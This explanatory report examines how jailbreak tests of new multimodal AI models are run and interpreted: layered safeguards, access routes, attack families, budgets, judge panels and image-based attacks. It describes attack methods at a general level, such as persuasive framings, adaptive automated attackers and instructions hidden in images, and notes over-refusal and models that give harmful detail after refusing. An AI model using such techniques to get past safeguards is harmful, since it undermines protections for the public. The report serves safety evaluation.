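# Jailbreak testing of newly released multimodal AI models: what early results establish

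## What is tested after a release, and by whom?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards against giving harmful help. When a developer releases a new model, people outside the company begin looking for jailbreaks within hours or days, and some publish results the same week. This is a form of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to expose a system's weaknesses by making it fail.

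Many of the models that testers examine after a release are multimodal, meaning that they take in or produce more than one kind of data. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video but replies only in text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* describes a sister model that takes the same four inputs and produces video with sound. Testing either model with typed questions alone leaves its other inputs unexamined.

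### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

Developers stack several safeguards so that if an attack gets past one, another may still stop it. The launches of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show this arrangement in some detail.

Developers give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the full set of safeguards, but only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, which had some of them lifted. OpenAI similarly varies access by account. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a set of tasks that require writing code to prove a software flaw can be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of those tasks without Daybreak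 Blue, the company's access tier for vetted defenders, and 92% with it.

Requests next pass through an input classifier. Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor. Anthropic set them to err on the side of blocking, so they also block some harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Unusually, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model, trained to reason about policy, to decide which responses to block.

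OpenAI trained the biology refusals of Astra, the main model, separately from its classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same prompts. Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

If the model begins to answer, an output classifier checks what it writes. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before producing each word. When their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it or let it resume.

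The last layer of protection is reviewing activity after it happens. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them.

This last layer complicates testing. A screenshot of a harmful answer, if genuine, shows that the earlier layers let one exchange through, but not whether OpenAI would have let the account continue through the many such exchanges that a serious project needs. OpenAI also tightens the limits on suspicious accounts, so a tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one login may end up testing a stricter product than they started with.

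### One name, several products

A phrase like "we tested GPT-6 Astra" therefore doesn't specify which configuration was tested. The system card alone covers several. Its main jailbreak scores are for the bare model, without the production classifiers, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer of the safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's capabilities with the classifiers off, then tested refusals on a configuration with safeguards on. The difference between configurations is even clearer with Fable 5. Its underlying model is far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development, but Anthropic found that Fable 5 itself performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers route the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has kept this design. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September successors, describes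 them as one model with classifiers added to the Fable version.

Test results also depend on how the model is reached. Most people use a chat app, but researchers usually prefer the application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests, because it is easier to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points higher. The team then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated system prompts (hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's message) and varying the reasoning and sampling settings, but this did not reliably close the gap.

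Those tests covered knowledge, reasoning, bias and sycophancy, and the 3.4-point difference was modest. Differences in protective behaviour can be much larger. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared how chatbots respond to users who seem to be losing touch with reality, and found that GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API. For GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and overall the app behaved somewhat worse than the API.

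Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four companies' models the same account of an injury after a fight, 30 times each through the API, the text app and the voice app. Through the API, no model ever asked whether the user was safe. In the text app, one model asked in 28 of 30 replies and another never did. All four told the user to get medical care in every API and text app reply, but in only 10 to 25 of 30 voice app replies. These differences cannot be attributed to the route alone, because the app and the API did not always run the same model. Gemini's API replies came from 3.1 Flash-Lite and its app replies from 3.5 Flash. The results still reflect what a tester would encounter, since developers seldom disclose exactly which version an app runs.

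None of these researchers measured jailbreaks, but OpenAI's documentation indicates that safeguards also differ between access routes. Its monitor for catching Astra when it acts outside a user's instructions covers the app and the newer of two APIs, but not the older one. The monitor receives some requests through the newer API without any link to earlier requests, and in those cases it cannot pause the conversation.

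Anthropic offers Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Its 30-day retention rule applies to both routes, so the same data is available for later monitoring. That is little evidence that the other layers are the same, so a test result from one route may not hold for the other.

Products also change while keeping the same name. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market over a reported jailbreak, and when it returned on July 1 it had a new classifier. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier would also block more harmless coding requests. A test from June 10 and a test from July 2 therefore cover different products. Anthropic announced this change, but other changes go unannounced. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tracked how far chatbots would endorse a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, one version of Grok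 gave the claim a score of about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the web score had dropped to nearly zero.

Some safeguards are deliberately hidden from users. The day after Fable 5's launch, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted a system card passage about a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier AI systems. Users were not notified when it took effect. A tester who received a poor answer on that subject could not have known whether the safeguard or a limit of the model caused it.

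### What counts as a jailbreak

People use "jailbreak" loosely, and launch-week posts often run it together with three other things.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent reading it will do something its user never asked for. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The terms overlap somewhat, because OpenAI also counts a user's attempt to override the system's or developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, but the two still need separate figures. The system card's attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra, across 15 attempts per scenario, is not a jailbreak rate, because all the attacks were indirect prompt injections.

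Testers also try to make a model reveal its system prompt. A screenshot of the leak can look impressive, but the instructions are often not secret. Anthropic publishes its own and excludes such leaks from its jailbreak programme.

The third is a plain mistake. A model that invents a fact has not been jailbroken, even if the invention is dangerous. If someone asks a harmful question in plain words and the classifier misses it, that isn't a jailbreak either, because no technique was involved. It is a failure of the safeguard, possibly a worse one than a jailbreak, unless the developer meant to allow the answer. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders need to find them.

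A dispute over Fable 5 shows how much a jailbreak claim can depend on the definition of a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model, and posted screenshots and what he presented as its system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers intact. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Under the broad definition, getting past any safeguard is a jailbreak, including talking a model out of a refusal. Anthropic was using a narrower definition, under which a jailbreak must also deliver meaningful help with something highly dangerous.

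Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe and, in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts it with getting a model to say something toxic once. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one question would leave that person stuck at the next.

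Anthropic adds a milder category, minor jailbreaks. It blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it gets answers only to requests of that kind. The category is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decides which jailbreaks belong in it, and by the end of June it had placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 there.

### Testing before release

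Developers usually attack a new model before outsiders do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that nine specify when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

The developer's own staff start with the largest advantage. OpenAI's red-teamers could read both Astra's chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) and the internal policies behind its safeguards. In one part of their automated attacks, running the model under attack alone took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The red-teamers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures before launch.

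Four invited private red-teaming companies attacked Astra's safeguards through a special testing interface, which showed them at what stage a request had been blocked. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to unlock something the policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability survived the attack. Because these criteria were demanding, the result doesn't rule out lesser jailbreaks. SecureBio's test suggests that gaps may remain, since Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

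Governments also take part in testing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AISI, private firms and its own teams had together spent thousands of hours red teaming the model before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. The launch announcement, however, disclosed that the UK AISI had made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

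### Who starts at launch, and what they stand to gain

Anyone not invited to test a model early first gets access at its release. Journalists, customers and officials are also paying attention then, so the same finding gets far more notice in the first week than three months later.

Some models are released in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Until access widens, the only public evidence on the safeguards comes from the developer and those it chose for early access.

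Individuals tend to be the fastest testers, since they need only an ordinary account and a few free hours. Their reward is reputation, so they have more reason to publish a striking screenshot than a careful count of failed attempts. They have no contract with the developer and can publish what they like.

Security firms bring more staff and better records. Some work for developers before release, which gives them unusual access but makes the developer their client. Others sell filters and monitoring to companies that use AI models, and they gain from alarming results because the readers of their reports are possible customers. Developers gain from reassuring results, and they usually decide which of the tests they commission to publish. These interests are good reasons to ask for the method and the full count, though they do not make a finding false.

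A tester's employer can have conflicting interests. The report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal came from researchers at Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models through its cloud and also develops its own.

Academics have less of a commercial stake but are much slower. Wang and colleagues gathered their data between March and May 2026, sending no more than 150 queries every three hours to stay within the providers' limits. The ChatGPT models they tested were GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but by the time they published in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Non-profits such as SecureBio have rare expertise, for example in judging whether an answer about a pathogen is actually useful, but the developer has to invite them before they can test a model ahead of its launch.

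Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, runs competitions in which it pays members of the public to attack models whose names it conceals. In one contest, held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. 2.8% of the attempts worked, and all of those came from 1,179 people. Hiding the names keeps contestants from favouring or targeting a company, but the prizes encourage them to look for whatever the rules count as a break. Gray Swan also runs its own tests on new releases, and by early December its tracker had reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both released little more than two weeks earlier. It is not a complete outsider, because it worked with OpenAI on the prompt-injection tests in the Astra system card.

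Government institutes have no product to sell, and they can combine early access with months or years of experience. By the time of his talk, Davies's team had spent two years on this work, with most of the leading developers. The team reports attacks to the developers and helps to fix the weaknesses. This cooperation makes the work less open, because much of what the institutes learn reaches the public through the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after the June repair, but Anthropic announced the verdict, "extraordinarily strong", in its own post about the model's return.

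## How is a rapid jailbreak test run?

Rapid jailbreak tests follow much the same order. The testers choose a target, collect harmful requests, select attacks, set a budget, run the attacks, score the answers, re-check the apparent successes and report the result. In most of these steps, they make a choice that can change the attack success rate as much as switching models would.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin ran a rapid jailbreak test on three Anthropic models. Its first results, in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, compared those two models and were published on June 15, 2026, six days after Fable 5's launch. The institute later added Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and tightened its scoring. The attacks it ran against all three models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.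 How far the newest model's worse result reflects the model itself depends on how the institute handled each step of the test.

### Fixing the target

A tester has to record the exact model, the access route and the dates. With Fable 5, the most important setting is whether another model takes over after a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic explains in its help pages that this switching is automatic in the Claude apps but off by default on the API. When it is off, the customer receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response contains no text if the classifier acted before the model wrote anything.

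A tester who leaves model switching off therefore has no answer to score and records a failed attack. If switching is on, another model answers, and the tester may mistakenly report its text as a jailbreak of Fable 5. The mistake can affect a whole conversation, because the API can send later messages straight to the replacement model for about an hour after a switch. Each reply includes a field naming the model that produced it, which a careful tester checks every time.

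The institute's first results are for the launch version of Fable 5, which did not have the classifier that Anthropic added in July. Anthropic has also retrained the model's biology classifier since the launch to let more harmless questions through.

The institute cautions that it did not model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring, and that these would lower the success rate further. This caveat is probably overstated for Fable 5, whose classifiers run on the API as well as in the apps. Unless the institute had special access, its attacks already had to get past those classifiers.

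### Choosing the harmful intents

A harmful intent is a single harmful request used as a test item, and it counts as one item no matter how many wordings the attacker tries. The institute used 7,826 harmful intents across ten categories and 55 subcategories.

The mix of categories matters most here because the headline rate is an average over all of them. In the June results, Fable 5's jailbreak rate was near zero on cybersecurity, while Opus 4.8's reached double digits on cybersecurity, child safety, economic crime and harmful content. Child safety was among the weakest categories for both models. Fable 5 would have looked almost unbreakable if tested only on cybersecurity, and worse than its average if tested only on child safety.

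Studies that test different intents can therefore seem to reach conflicting results. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report finding no universal jailbreak when they tested Fable 5 in July for the research organisation FAR.AI. A month earlier, the institute had counted hundreds of successes. But the FAR.AI team asked only about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, where developers concentrate their safeguards, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The institute counted every intent that an attack unlocked, even if the same attack failed on others.

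A test that uses only harmful requests cannot distinguish a robust model from an unhelpful one, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of national-security risks, therefore pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart, so that refusing everything counts as over-refusal.

Testers also have to decide whether to publish their intents. Publication lets others repeat the test, but the intents may then end up in the training data of later models, which could do well on them without improving on others. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, so outsiders have to trust its selection.

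### Fixed, persuasive and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that the tester fixes in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's answers. In automated tests, a second AI model usually generates the attacks, revising its approach after each refusal and trying again.

The institute used four families of attack. One disguised the wording of a request in fixed ways. Another was persuasive, presenting the request in a single message with a justification meant to make it seem acceptable. The other two were adaptive. All four used typed text, so the study provides no evidence about how these models handle attacks through images.

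The fixed disguises almost never worked. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, the confirmed success rate was 0.17% against one of the two June models and 0.04% against the other. The more successful adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5% of intents against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5, under the institute's June scoring. The institute concluded that adaptive attacks beat static ones "decisively", and that disguise alone no longer works against frontier models.

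The results support the claim about disguises for the two models the institute tested, but the contrast between static and adaptive attacks is too simple. Timm and colleagues define an attack as static if it doesn't use the target's replies, even if a language model rewrites the request. The institute's persuasive attack is also static by this definition, because it sends one message and does not learn from the answer. It did poorly against Fable 5, but against Fable 5.1 it worked nearly as well as the adaptive attack.

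Static attacks can also work well on other companies' models. The FAR.AI team excluded adaptive methods and tested 1,000 random combinations of known static techniques, including role-play, false claims of authority and disguises. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So far, only some developers seem to have made their frontier models resistant to static attacks.

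The mix of attacks can also change which model ranks as safest. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that ran over several turns of conversation, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Pooling the results can hide such differences. Fixed attacks are easy to run in bulk, so a tester can make almost any well-trained model look safe by including tens of thousands of them in an overall rate.

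MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, recommends choosing attacks from a systematic classification and documenting every variant, because testers who assemble their own informal collections measure different things. It also recommends running the same requests with and without the attack. Otherwise, a tester may credit a technique with answers that the model would have given to a plain question.

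### Setting a budget and running the attacks

A budget can limit money, time, the number of intents or the number of attempts per intent. The limit on attempts affects the result most directly, because an attacker who can retry usually succeeds more often.

Gray Swan, for example, reports the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's test of chemical misuse. An attacker with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.986²⁰, or about 25%. Real attempts are not independent, since if one wording of an intent fails, similar wordings may well fail too, but the gap between 1.4% and 25% shows why a rate per attempt and a rate per intent should not appear in the same ranking.

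The institute's attacker made hundreds of thousands of attempts with no human expert involved. Adaptive attacks that succeeded usually did so within one or two rounds of revision, which suggests that the attacker would have found most of them with a somewhat smaller budget. A more persistent or more skilled attacker might still have found many others. In one of its own cyber tests, Anthropic allows an automated attacker 400 calls to the model per task and lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a safeguard blocks it.

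The developer's pricing can also affect the budget. Anthropic does not charge for a cyber request that a classifier blocks before the model writes anything, but it does charge for a blocked biology request, to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. All blocked requests count towards the customer's usage limits. A test with many biology intents therefore costs more than an equally large cybersecurity test, even if neither gets an answer.

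Large automated runs can also fail to finish. The institute's other adaptive campaign was incomplete for both June models. It covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and only 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it partway. The Fable 5 campaign missed five of the ten categories entirely. The institute reported 162 successes and a rate of 4.30% under its June scoring, and called both figures a lower bound. The count is a lower bound, since testing more intents could only have added successes, but the rate is not. The two figures imply about 3,770 intents, roughly the number in the 27 subcategories tested, so the missing subcategories could have moved the rate in either direction. The institute rightly left this campaign out of its matched comparison.

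### Scoring the answers and re-checking the successes

A person or a model judges whether each answer counts as a success for the attacker. People cannot read every answer when there are hundreds of thousands of attempts, so testers usually have a model sort them first. The model may count a fluent but useless answer as a success, so testers need to re-check its results.

The institute sent every apparent success to a panel of judge models. In June the panel had three judges, and two had to agree. The later version used five judges, four of which had to agree, and the same panel for all three target models.

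The stricter rule lowered the totals for both models. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, the institute had counted 1,620 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. With the new panel, the totals fell to 1,315 and 620. This removed about 19% of the Opus 4.8 successes and 12% of the Fable 5 successes, all of which had already passed one re-check. Because the drop was larger for Opus 4.8, a different panel can change the gap between models as well as their totals.

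A panel that sees only apparent successes can throw out false ones, but it never sees harmful answers that the initial scoring missed. Some testers therefore also check a sample of the apparent failures. MLCommons adds that testers should examine a judge's accuracy separately for each family of attack, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

### From a count to a headline rate

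For the matched comparison, the institute used one adaptive and one persuasive attack, both of which it had run on all 7,826 intents against all three models. That makes 15,652 pairs of intent and attack for each model. The panel confirmed successes in 1,282 of these pairs for Fable 5.1, which is the published rate of 8.19%.

With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The usual margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points for Fable 5.1 and less for Fable 5. The larger uncertainty is what the rates measure, because a model can have a low rate either by answering safely or by not answering at all. The institute therefore also calculated each model's success rate on only the prompts it had answered.

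| Model | Both attacks, all intents | Adaptive attack, answered prompts only | Persuasive attack, answered prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's large advantage over Opus 4.8 on the adaptive attack nearly disappears when unanswered prompts are excluded. Dividing the headline figures by the share of prompts answered gives lower numbers than the adaptive attack's success rates on answered prompts, at least partly because the headline figures average the adaptive attack with the less successful persuasive one.

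We can still estimate the share of prompts each model answered. Fable 5's average success rate of 2.72% over two attacks means that the two rates add up to 5.44%. The persuasive attack worked on at most 0.7% of intents, so the adaptive attack must have worked on between 4.7% and 5.4%. If that corresponds to 9.7% of the answered prompts, Fable 5 answered only about half of the prompts. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives at least 83%.

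These shares are estimates. An adaptive attack sends several prompts for each intent, and the target may answer only some of them. Whether such an intent counts as "answered" changes the denominator and therefore the rate.

Not answering is a legitimate defence because it gives an attacker no help, so the rate over all intents is the better guide to what this attacker obtained from the product as it stood. It is a poor guide to what will happen if the developer later loosens the classifiers. The rate among answered prompts is more informative about that, but each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5's classifiers stopped the most dangerous prompts, the rest were easier to handle safely, and the comparison between models is no longer like for like.

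A good report therefore gives both rates, the share of unanswered prompts, the results by category and attack, and the rules for judging. The institute published much of this and warned against quoting any single number before reading its list of limitations. Its conclusion that the models "remain reliably breakable" is harder to defend, because someone with one particular harmful goal would have failed with either attack more than nine times out of ten on average. The results do show that an attacker who tries thousands of goals will collect hundreds of harmful answers without expert help.

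### Why the newer model scored worse

This is probably partly because Anthropic made Fable 5.1 less restrictive on purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company said its safeguards would step in 85% less often on biology and medical questions, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless work, but a looser classifier is also likely to let some disguised harmful requests reach the model.

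That cannot be the full explanation, because Fable 5.1 also did worse on the prompts it answered, especially the persuasive ones. Its rates for the adaptive and persuasive attacks over all intents add up to 16.38%. The adaptive attack accounts for at most 12.1 points of that, so the persuasive attack must have worked on at least 4.3% of all intents. Against Fable 5 it worked on at most 0.7%, so the rate rose at least sixfold.

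Anthropic's own tests had similar results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that, through the API and without the extra production safeguards, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic or historical exercise. It sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, which a strict judge would count as a success for the attacker.

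The attacks may not have caused every success. Fable 5.1 gave an undesirable response to about 5% of Anthropic's harmful requests, which were made directly, without an automated attacker. The model might also have answered some of the requests behind the institute's 1,282 successes if asked plainly. Subtracting one rate from the other would not reliably correct for this, because the two tests used different requests and grading.

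Anthropic measured almost no decline when it used the Claude app's system prompt. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 99.53% of the time, compared with 99.54% for Fable 5. The two models were also about equally robust in Anthropic's automated cyber test with safeguards on. The institute's ranking may therefore hold for general harms through the API but not for the app or for cyberattacks.

The test also changed, because the institute used a different attacking model for the Fable 5.1 round, which came months after the others. The persuasive attack's success depends on how well the attacker writes a single message, so a better writer would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Anthropic found a decline without using the institute's attacker, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but how much easier is uncertain. The institute could narrow this down by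 retesting Fable 5 with the new attacker, although Anthropic has changed that model's classifiers since June.

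## What do images, audio and video change?

The Italian institute's attack programs sent only text. If a model also accepts images or audio, attackers can use those to make requests, and if it generates images or video, they can ask for those too. Reports on multimodal jailbreaks often treat these two problems as one. If a photo helps someone extract written instructions for a weapon, the harm comes from the instructions rather than the photo. A sexual image of a real person is harmful in itself, even if the attacker got it with one typed sentence.

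### Why a safeguard can miss the same request in another form

In a multimodal model, a component called an encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the numbers for the typed text. Developers teach models to refuse largely by training them on text requests paired with refusals. The same request written inside a picture reaches the model as different numbers, which may be too unlike the training examples to trigger a refusal, even though the model can read the request.

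Separate classifiers can fail for simpler reasons. One that reads only the typed message will miss a request contained in a picture. Adding a second classifier for pictures doesn't fully solve this, because a harmless-looking photo and a harmless-looking question can together make a harmful request. Detecting that requires checking both together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a check for the company's image generator, along with a check of the typed request beforehand and a check of the finished image before the user sees it.

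In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested image-editing models by putting each harmful instruction in the picture itself and leaving the text field empty. They also sent some of the requests as text. Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 refused most of these text versions but far fewer of the visual versions of the same requests. Across all 1,054 pictures, the attack got past Nano Banana Pro's safeguards 80.9% of the time and GPT Image 1.5's about 70% of the time. The rates fell to 70.6% and 52.0% when only valid edits with a high harm score counted as successes.

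The team also tried a defence that makes the model answer a written question about whether the result would be safe before it edits the image. A locally run version of Qwen-Image-Edit carried out every request without this question and 66.9% with it. This suggests that the model could recognise some of the harm when it had to consider it in words. But most of the attacks still worked, and Qwen-Image-Edit was also weak against written requests, so the switch from written to visual requests explains only part of the problem.

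### When a picture goes in and text comes out

A tester has to send the same request with and without a picture to find out whether the picture helps an attacker. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) made this comparison at Appen, a data-labelling company, in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They tested four models that developers have since replaced. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts in 363 pairs. One prompt in each pair combined text with an image, and the other used the same strategy in text alone. Seventeen people rated the models' 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written each one.

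Overall, the attack success rate was 35% for text alone and 31% with images. The paper defines this rate as a share of prompts, but its figures match the share of individual ratings above 1, so even a single "mildly harmful" rating raises them. Counting only ratings of 3 ("moderately harmful") or higher lowers all the rates but does not change the pattern.

| Model | Text only, any harm | With image, any harm | Text only, moderate or worse | With image, moderate or worse |
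|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% | 9% | 3% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% | 55% | 52% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% | 26% | 36% |

The overall difference is small because two large effects mostly cancel out. Images made attacks on GPT-4o much less successful and attacks on Qwen VL Plus more successful, so only Qwen showed the expected weakness.

The success rates alone can't explain GPT-4o's result. OpenAI may have made the model more cautious about images, or the model may have misread some of the pictures and given useless answers. Any protection that comes from misreading would fade as models get better at reading pictures, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about current models.

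Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested newer models about a month after GPT-5.2's release. For text, they applied 30 attacks to each of 100 harmful requests. For images, they used 8,138 combinations of image and text from three public collections. They also tested both text and images with harmful requests that contained no attack. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated judge rated safe, except for one of the text tests without attacks, which scored multiple-choice answers against a key.

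| Model | Text, ordinary | Text, under attack | Images, ordinary | Images, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 83.3 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 72.0 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

The tests by Ma and colleagues don't establish that attacks through images are far less dangerous than attacks through text, even though the results look that way. All the image attacks were static, while some of the text attacks were adaptive, and the adaptive ones were among the most effective. The team left out adaptive image attacks because making the images takes too long and gives unstable results.

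The text scores may also be too low. The judge labeled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers to text attacks as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it labeled at least a quarter of the answers as both refusals and unsafe. A model can refuse and then give harmful detail anyway, but this rate is high enough to warrant checking the judge's labels.

Models also seem to resist older image attacks better than newer ones. Gemini 3 Pro answered safely 90% of the time on the 2023 collection, 74% on the 2024 collection and 62% on the 2025 collection. Qwen3-VL, Doubao and Grok show the same decline. Part of the decline may be because the team used only the hard portion of the 2025 collection. But developers have also had longer to train against older attacks, so a good score on a well-known collection may mostly reflect that training.

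GPT-5.2 is the exception, scoring at least 94% on all three collections. It did better under attack than on ordinary harmful requests with images, perhaps because the attacks were easier to recognise. Ma and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the model to do similarly well against adaptive image attacks, which they didn't run. Their text results give reason to doubt this, because the same model did far worse when the tests included adaptive attacks.

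The ordinary requests allow a somewhat fairer comparison between text and images. GPT-5.2 and Grok scored about the same on both, Qwen3-VL did slightly better with images, and Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao did worse with images, by about 6 and 10 points. The team had removed easy items from three of its five text collections but from none of the image collections, which makes those two drops harder to dismiss. The text and image items still differed, so this comparison is weaker than Ford's matched pairs.

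Results also varied with what the pictures contained. All five models safely handled at least 87% of a collection that paired pictures and questions that are harmless separately but harmful together. On a collection of memes, where the harm often depends on cultural context, the models' rates of safe responses ranged from 55% to 89%. Models may therefore be less vulnerable to requests split between words and pictures than the theory suggests, at least when no attacker has refined the requests.

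Gray Swan's contest for image attacks produced many more confirmed jailbreaks, but it had no text-only comparison. Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks* reports that contestants attacked six models between March 19 and April 20, 2025, and that judges confirmed 14,448 of their 41,233 submissions. That is 35%, but Croft gives a rate of 7.5% by dividing the successes by all 193,309 conversational turns. By that measure, the rate was about 5.2% for the strongest model and 9.4% for the weakest.

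Some of the contest's tasks had no real text equivalent, such as working out a street address from a photo of a skyline. A model that can do this creates a risk that a text-only model doesn't, even if the picture doesn't weaken its refusals. Other tasks asked for things a person could also request in text, such as how to make a parcel bomb, and it is unclear how much the image contributed to these. The winner used one role-play scenario for every goal, moved part of each request into the picture, and said all the techniques he knew from text attacks remained useful.

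Croft adds that half the models refuse a certain fraudulent request without its picture but comply when the picture is included, though Croft gives no counts. Judges also struggled to score responses to optical illusions, because they had to decide whether misjudging an illusion was a safety failure or only a mistake about geometry.

### When the picture is the harmful result

An image generator can respond to a harmful request by drawing something harmless, which is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker. Tests of image generators need a category for this response, which text tests often leave out. OpenAI therefore counts three outcomes. When it tested the main model in ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the model drew a safe image 77.0% of the time, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with an unsafe image that the user would have seen.

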